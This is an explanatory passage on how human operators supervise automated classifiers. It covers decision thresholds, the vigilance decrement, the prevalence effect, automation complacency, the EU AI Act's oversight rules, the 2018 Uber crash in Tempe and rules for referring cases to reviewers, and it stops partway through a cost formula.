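# Human operators supervising automated classifiers, and the handover of decisions from automation to people

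## How people and automated classifiers share decisions

A learned classifier is a program trained on examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent card payments, hospitals use them to pick out the scans a radiologist should look at first, and social media companies use them to find posts that break a rule. These organisations usually also employ operators, who watch the classifier, judge the cases it passes on, or take over when it fails. Research on this arrangement draws on machine learning to understand the classifier's behaviour, and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which developed around the work of pilots and plant operators.

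### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier usually attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its answer. A fraud classifier might give one payment a score of 0.83 for "fraud" and another 0.40. The bank chooses a decision threshold, say 0.7, and blocks every payment that scores above it.

Two figures measure how well this works: sensitivity, the share of real positives (here, fraudulent payments) that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of negatives that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the classifier flags more fraud and also more legitimate payments. The right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A bank that wrongly flags a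 legitimate payment (a false positive) annoys a customer, but if a hospital misses a breast cancer (a false negative), the patient may die.

A classifier is well calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, of 1,000 payments with a fraud score of 0.8, about 800 should be fraudulent. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If a program gave every payment the same score, equal to the overall fraud rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

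Checking any of these figures requires the correct answers, called labels. After deployment, labels are often late or expensive, and some never arrive. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent charge for weeks, and confirming a tumour can require a biopsy. If a classifier lets a harmful post through and no user complains, the platform may never find out.

A delay in getting labels matters most under distribution shift, when the data a classifier receives differs from the data it was trained and tested on. A hospital can cause a shift by buying a new scanner, since the new images may differ in contrast or noise from those the classifier learned from. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and attributes it to conditions that were rare in the system's training data. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration measured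 before a shift may not hold after it, and an organisation that waits for labels can keep trusting the old figures for weeks. Researchers have developed ways to estimate accuracy without labels, but these require assumptions of their own.

### A stream of 10,000 items

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 items a day, of which 100 are positive, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its daily results would be as follows.

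| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 10 positives and raises 495 false positives. Only about 15% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer will overturn five or six for every one they uphold. The 10 misses are among 9,415 cleared items, or about 1 in 940. Someone who inspected 100 randomly chosen cleared items a day would find a miss roughly once every nine or ten days.

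Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. It is just under 95% in this example, but a program that cleared every case would reach 99%.

Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95% and reduced specificity to 90%, misses would fall from 10 to 5 and false positives would double to 990, which is 99 extra false alarms for each extra positive caught. A loss of sensitivity can be almost impossible for an operator to notice from the number of flags. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% with specificity unchanged, misses would double, but daily flags would only fall from 585 to 575. Chance alone moves the number of false positives by about 20 from one day to the next, assuming independent errors.

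### Three roles for people

People can share such a stream with a classifier in three ways. They can decide every case, using the classifier's answer as advice. They can decide only the cases that the classifier refers to them. Or they can watch while the classifier decides, and step in if something looks wrong. In the example, people make 10,000 decisions a day in the first role, perhaps a few hundred in the second, and none in the third unless something looks wrong, although the person watching is still responsible for the whole stream.

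Researchers divide the field in slightly different ways. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a study of human and AI confidence in joint decisions, also describes a range from AI that advises people to AI that makes decisions under human supervision. In its middle arrangement, the person and the AI each make a suggestion, for instance about a stock price, and the outcome depends on how far they agree. In referral, by contrast, a case goes to either the classifier or a person.

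The human's role is also commonly described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses "in the loop" when a human approves the system's output and "on the loop" when a human monitors the system and can intervene. Her talk appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. However, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists apply "human in the loop" to quite different arrangements, so it is safer to state what the person does.

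A person's actual work can also drift from the job description. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether officers were deferring to the tool, since careful officers would also agree most of the time with a tool that was mostly right. But if officers accept an answer because the machine gave it (one form of automation bias), the decision is in effect automated, even if the organisation says a person makes it.

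A handover is any transfer of decisions from the classifier to people, and it can be a referral or a takeover. In a referral, a single case goes to a person and the classifier keeps deciding the rest. In a takeover, people assume the whole task or a whole category of cases, as when a bank switches off its fraud model after a faulty update and sends every payment to analysts. A referral requires some reason to doubt the classifier on that case, while a takeover requires evidence that the classifier has got worse in general, which no single case can supply. A referral also adds just one item to a queue, whereas the bank's takeover gives 10,000 payments a day to analysts who had been judging a few hundred.

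An automated system hands decisions to people only if someone has built it to do so. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will pass control to people in unusual situations as a flawed assumption. A system can register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no rule for referring the case. A sensible rule, in the briefing's example, is for a welfare system to alert an operator when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income.

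### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the operator. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, but her argument starts from a general point about design. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and these tend to be the hard ones.

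Operators who monitor an automated system get less practice at controlling it themselves. Bainbridge points out that physical skills decay without use, and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when they have to take over. Takeovers usually happen because something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. An operator who must take over suddenly also has no time to get a feel for the state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

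Monitoring is no easier, because the operator must check a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. A person can't verify a computer's decisions in real time if the computer works faster and weighs more factors. The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why it should be trusted to assess the results. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Her suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible.

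*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Some of it, such as the loss of timing in manual control, has no obvious counterpart in judging images or payments. The part about practice applies more directly. An analyst who sees only the cases that are difficult for a classifier no longer sees the ordinary ones, and analysts presumably get much of their sense of what is odd from seeing ordinary cases.

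Bainbridge gave two reasons for keeping people in the role: automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The EDPS adds a third, protection against bias and misclassification. Another is the hope of synergy, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework paper from the Dagstuhl seminar, describes as people correcting the erroneous outputs and trusting the rest, so that the pair does better than either alone. The EDPS, however, considers it a flawed assumption that combined systems work better. In the 10,000-item stream, the hope is reasonable for the 585 flags, because a competent reviewer could remove most of the false positives. Nobody will catch the 10 misses, though, without also looking at cleared items.

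The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, or as a safety net that excuses deploying a defective algorithm.

### What European law requires

Some systems also need human oversight by law, because Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires it for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which the law requires a third-party conformity assessment (Annex I of the Act), or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III. An ordinary spam filter fits neither description. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk,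 so adding a reviewer does not remove a system from the category.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
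- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar.

Remote biometric identification is subject to a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

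The fourth item corresponds roughly to the single case and the fifth to the whole task. Halting in a safe state makes sense for a machine tool, but its meaning is less clear for a stream of decisions. If a content filter stops, posts either go up unchecked or wait in a queue, and neither is plainly safe. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar had the same difficulty with software that matches applicants to jobs.

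The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be in a position to know about the tendency, and sets no limit on how often they may give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls workload and targets.

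Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment classifier sold to private employers in 2026 and not significantly redesigned might therefore never come under Article 14.

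Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the decision chain, and argues that the oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a structurally different role.

### When oversight counts as effective

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to mitigate risks sufficiently. They say its effectiveness depends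 on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these conditions as having enough knowledge to recognise a risk, the means to act on it, command of one's own faculties (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

The EDPS has a similar list but replaces self-control with agency, meaning the real freedom to overrule the system. Both lists draw on a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, so their overlap is not independent confirmation. The EDPS's cases show how oversight can fail when one condition is unmet, even if the others appear to be met on paper. Job advisers in Poland's employment services had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged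 or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, staff could in theory have stopped wrong notices, but management's targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

The 10,000-item stream makes epistemic access hard to achieve. A reviewer who sees only the 585 flagged items will never see any of the 10 misses, however skilled, rested and conscientious they are. The EDPS suggests reviewing a sample of decisions when there are too many to check them all, with more scrutiny for risky or low-confidence cases, but concedes that this finds errors only after they have taken effect. Showing the operator all the cleared items would restore access but weaken self-control. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). When a system seldom fails,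 they also tend to check it less often than its failure rate warrants, which researchers call complacency.

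## Why people watching a reliable system miss its errors

The vigilance decrement and complacency are two reasons operators miss a good classifier's errors. A third is that rare targets are easy to miss even in the first few minutes of a watch. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects separately, using different tasks, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, the clock test, and published his results in 1948. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. The pointer made a double jump twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, and the observer had to press a key each time. The double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying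 attention, but in a two-hour session observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, came early in the session.

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to see a double jump, and someone watching a live feed of a classifier's decisions is in much the same position. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of how people read medical images, points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until they choose to move on. People inspecting stored posts or scans can also work at their own pace. They can still miss things, but for a reason that has little to do with how long they have been working.

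### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of ways to organise mammogram reading, notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

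Targets in real screening work are often even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, since tumours can be faint and people hide weapons on purpose.

When targets become rare, searchers seem to give up sooner and to want more evidence before they call something a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. After a few hundred images with almost no targets, answering "no" quickly has been correct nearly every time.

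### Weaker discrimination or a stricter criterion

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes two ways of missing a positive. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is positive. Positives give more evidence on average, but the amount varies within each group, so positives and negatives form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer says "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

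The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can tell positives from negatives. Psychologists call it sensitivity, but it is not the share of positives flagged, which goes by the same name and also depends on the cut-off. The criterion, c, measures where the cut-off lies. If H is the share of positives the reviewer catches and F the share of negatives they wrongly flag, then

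d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A c of zero puts the cut-off midway between the two curves, and a positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to say "positive".

In the running example, the classifier clears 9,415 items each day, including 10 positives it has missed. Suppose a reviewer inspects all 9,415 with a d′ of 3, which is good performance.

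| Reviewer | d′ | Positives found, of 10 | False alarms, of 9,405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off midway between the curves | 3 | 9.3 | 628 |
| Stricter cut-off | 3 | 6.9 | 58 |
| Midway reviewer's cut-off, weaker discrimination | 2 | 6.9 | 628 |
| Cut-off that gives the fewest errors in total | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |

A stricter cut-off and weaker discrimination can each make the reviewer miss two or three more of the ten positives. Only the number of false alarms distinguishes the two causes. It falls from 628 to 58 if the reviewer has become stricter, but stays at 628 if the reviewer has become worse at telling positives from negatives. An organisation that counts only misses can't know whether its reviewers need a rest and better images, or a reason to say "positive" more often.

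A reviewer who tried to make as few mistakes as possible would find about two of the ten. Only 1 in 940 of the doubtful items is positive, so a person who cleared the whole pile without looking would make only ten mistakes. Minimising mistakes is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If the organisation considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms, a reviewer using the best cut-off would find nearly eight of the ten and raise about 116 false alarms. All these figures assume bell curves of equal width, and a d′ of 3 may be too high, because the positives that got past the classifier are probably harder than average for people as well.

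In laboratory studies, making targets rare mostly changes people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low rate of targets (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference in d′, which measures how well people tell targets from non-targets, was small (0.13) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with usable data. Few experiments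 tested target rates below 1%, whereas the rate in the example's cleared pile is about 0.1%.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing there. Operators of deployed classifiers seldom get feedback this quickly, so many laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the criterion moves the other way, and people stretch a category to cover milder cases as clear ones become rare. A moderator who rarely sees real hate speech and never learns whether earlier decisions were right might start removing posts that are merely rude.

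The vigilance decrement has more mixed causes. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) falls over a watch when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In slower or easier tasks, most of the decline in detections comes from observers adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Judging a fast stream of images against a written policy looks more like the demanding kind of task.

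### Complacency in a flight simulator

Complacency, unlike the two accounts so far, concerns people who don't look at the item. The standard study is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple PC flight simulator, in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed.

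For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, at either 14 of every 16 malfunctions caught (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56%). For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at catching the routine's failures. They caught about 33% on average, against 82% for those with alternating reliability. People who did the gauge task by hand, alongside their other tasks, detected over 70% of malfunctions.

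When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently and the automation's reliability made no difference, so poor eyesight or a dull display can't explain the result. The manual tasks drew attention away from the gauges, and steady automation gave people little reason to look back. The consistency of the automation's reliability seems to matter as well as its level, since some participants in the constant-reliability group had an automated routine that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. People would therefore be more likely to miss the errors of a classifier whose accuracy never visibly changes.

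Even the better routine failed on one malfunction in eight, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. In a study published in 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. When participants also had the other flight tasks to do, only about half noticed the failure. Fewer noticed it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Each participant contributed a single hit or miss, so the rates are imprecise, but the design more closely resembles monitoring a system that hardly ever fails.

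Experience does not seem to protect people either. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review treats complacency as closely related to automation bias because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### The dispute over what counts as complacent

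Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not show complacency, because an operator with several displays can't watch them all at once. If one gauge fails once an hour and the steering drifts every few seconds, even an optimal operator will spend most of the time on the steering and occasionally miss a gauge failure. On this view, to call someone complacent, a researcher must work out how often an optimal operator would check a display and show that the person checked it less often.

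Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), who develop a questionnaire on complacency in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that researchers have often measured it simply as failing to detect an error or responding too slowly. They consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, since complacency is supposed to explain the errors.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson modeled optimal monitoring in the multi-task flight simulator. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation did incur a higher penalty than others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Growing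 complacency should have made it less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the pattern. Their conclusion depends on the penalties they used, and a heavier penalty for missed failures might change it.

Merritt and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures had also looked less at the automation's display. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so looking near the display is not enough to catch failures.

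The dispute affects how an organisation should respond to missed failures. If operators are dividing their attention about as well as anyone could and still miss failures, telling them to stay alert will achieve little, and the organisation has to take away some of their other work or accept the misses. If they check the system less often than they should, the organisation can try to get them to check it more. A company that gives a moderator a queue of referred posts and a dashboard to watch at the same time has recreated the simulator's multi-task condition, and should expect the moderator to neglect the dashboard in favour of the queue.

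### Thoughts elsewhere

An operator with no other tasks may still think about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. When more of the flight was automated and they had no need to interact with the automation, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. The review suggests that complacency may link automation to mind wandering, because people who trust a system stop attending to it and start thinking about other things.

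The same team then tested the idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a drone round obstacles. It chose the wrong side in 40% of the conflicts in one session of about 50 minutes, and in 7% in another session on a different day. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, but contrary to the team's prediction, their minds wandered just as often with either. The experiment is weak evidence about people who have watched a nearly perfect system for years, because the participants were novices and even the better autopilot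 erred 7% of the time.

Mind wandering may also cause the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This need not contradict the finding about criteria. A person who answers "nothing there" out of habit while their mind wanders will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and this will show up in the formulas partly as a stricter criterion.

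An eye-movement study separates the effect of waiting from that of a long session. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each significant change it made was correct. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people responded more slowly, and before responding they had moved their eyes less and looked longer at one spot. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests falling alertness, but their responses did not slow.

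Accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout, but this figure leaves out the trials on which people gave no answer, roughly a tenth of the total. An operator who fails to notice an error also gives no answer. The eye data predicted only weakly whether a response would be fast or slow. The best classifier was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A camera used to warn a supervisor of an inattentive operator would need to be far more accurate.

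### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception system classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.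 Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked away from the road about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her, and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

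They also blamed Uber, which had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and did not deal effectively with complacency among its operators. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left no one else to watch the road. Managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera inside the car.

Moray and Inagaki's objection has little force here, because watching television for several seconds at about 40 miles an hour is not a sensible way to divide attention. The operator's lapse was extreme, but laboratory work on reliable automation would lead a company to expect it, and Uber had kept her as its main protection against the perception system's errors. The system also repeatedly changed its classification of what it had detected, which was a usable sign of trouble. These changes began more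 than four seconds before the impact, but nobody had built a rule that turned them into a warning.

### Planted targets

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove the prevalence effect. Researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, filmed them, and showed each display one half at a time. Having two people search gave mixed results.

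Adding more targets has worked better. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and check their performance, but the planted threats also make targets seem more common.

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback to a block of 250, either scattered through the block or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements raised detection of targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because people looked at targets they would otherwise never have looked at. A final experiment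 suggested that the improvement came from the belief that targets were common, not from the feedback itself.

The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, 160 people searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. This seriously limits the method's use in supervising a classifier, because the errors that matter most may be of a kind nobody has seen before. Planting examples of last year's frauds, for instance, will train reviewers to look for those frauds rather than new kinds.

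The effect on false alarms is uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and false alarms rose too. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their participants were searching for a letter T, a task that produces hardly any false alarms anyway. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read the images, though a second reader for every image is expensive.

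Planting positives is also difficult at scale. Real targets already made up 10% of trials in the student experiments. To reach that proportion among the 9,415 cleared items in the running example, the organisation would have to plant more than 1,000 positives every day.

### Auditing cleared items

Planting positives becomes practical if reviewers check only a random sample. Adding 11 to a daily audit of 100 cleared items raises the share of positives to about 10%.

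The audit is the only remedy here that shows people the classifier's misses, but it finds few of them. A perfect reviewer auditing 100 items a day would find a real miss every nine or ten days, and one who recognised only seven in ten would find one about every two weeks. A month without a find could mean that the classifier is working well, the auditor is not paying attention, or the sample contained no misses by chance. Planted items help to check the auditor's attention, since ten days of audits would include 110 of them, enough for a fair measure of how many positives the auditor catches. That measure will overstate the auditor's performance if the planted positives are easier to recognise than the ones the classifier misses.

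### Short watches

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour on the clock test with half an hour off kept up their initial level of detection. Later work on automation gives similar timings. The difference between constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight simulator, and in the drone experiment unrelated thoughts were most frequent in the last ten minutes of the session. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable starting point for the length of a live monitoring session, although the right length depends on the speed and difficulty of the stream.

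Rotation doesn't make positives any less rare, so a reviewer just back from a break still faces one in 940 and has the same reasons to say "no". Rotation also wouldn't have helped much in the flight simulator, where people had stopped checking the gauges because they were busy with something else.

### Periodic return to manual work

Bainbridge had recommended a spell of hands-on control in every shift to preserve skill, and such spells may also improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation, in three 30-minute sessions. Everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The researchers then had one group monitor the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before switching the automation back on. In a second group, only people whose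 monitoring had fallen below a set standard got the manual spell. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. The first two groups caught significantly more failures than before for the remaining 40 minutes or so.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from a simple neural network, that reproduces both the complacency effect and the benefit of returning control from time to time. The simulation shows that a basic learning mechanism could account for both, but it adds no new evidence about people. The 1996 experiment could not show how long the benefit lasts beyond 40 minutes, or whether it survives when failures are far rarer than in its simulator.

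For a stream of posts, scans or payments, the nearest equivalent would be a daily batch of ordinary items that the operator decides without seeing the classifier's answer. An operator who handled 300 randomly chosen items a day this way would see about three real positives a day, and roughly every three days one of them would be a positive that the classifier had missed. The batch would have to replace other work, because adding it to a full queue would give the operator another manual task that draws attention away from the classifier.

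## Rules for sending single cases to a person

Few organisations can afford to have people check every decision, and people who watch a reliable classifier for a long time miss many of its errors. Referral is meant to avoid both problems by giving people only the cases where they are likely to help. Most rules for picking those cases start from the classifier's confidence.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, assigns a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and a fixed penalty c to each referral. If the classifier's preferred answer has a probability p of being right, letting it decide carries an average penalty of 1 − p, while referring the case carries a penalty of c. Referral is therefore the better choice whenever p is below 1 − c. A bank that considers ten reviews as bad as one wrong decision would set c at 0.1 and refer every payment on which the classifier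 is less than 90% sure.

With two classes, the bank refers a payment if its probability of fraud lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. Outside this range, the exact probability makes no difference. If c is 0.2, the bank can block a payment once it knows that the probability of fraud is above 0.8, without knowing whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is more than 0.5, the bank never refers a payment, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

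The fixed cost c has to include reviewers' mistakes as well as their time. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong and each review costs 0.02 in staff time, c is 0.12.

### Two thresholds and a review budget

Many organisations know how many reviewers they have but couldn't put a price on a mistake. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from a review budget rather than a price per mistake. In their policy, the classifier rejects cases that score below a lower threshold and accepts those above an upper one, and people decide the rest. If the scores are calibrated and reviewers are never wrong, reviewing a case with score p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, which is 0.5 errors at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98. A given budget therefore prevents the most errors when reviewers get the cases closest to 0.5.

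When people review the cases the classifier is least sure of first, each further review is less likely to prevent an error. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with scores clustered near 0 and near 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured performance by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives found. With a fifth of the cases under review, the best F1 was about 0.93.

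Each additional batch of reviews prevents fewer errors. With scores distributed like theirs, a classifier with a single cut-off at 0.5 would make about 1,180 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewing the 2,000 least certain cases would remove about 475 of them, the next 2,000 about 290, and the last 2,000 only about 65. Preventing one error takes about four reviews in the first batch and about thirty in the last.

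Extra review stops being worthwhile much sooner if the classifier gives nearly every case a high-confidence score. Muric and Minton applied the method to their company's system for deciding whether two database records match, and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. They had no labels for these pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the classifier's scores, assuming these were calibrated. The result depends on that assumption and does not test it.

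### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

Reviewing the cases nearest 0.5 makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs k and a review costs c, and that reviewers are always right. Clearing a case whose probability of being positive is p costs kp on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. A review is worthwhile when both figures are greater than c, which means when

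c / k < p < 1 − c

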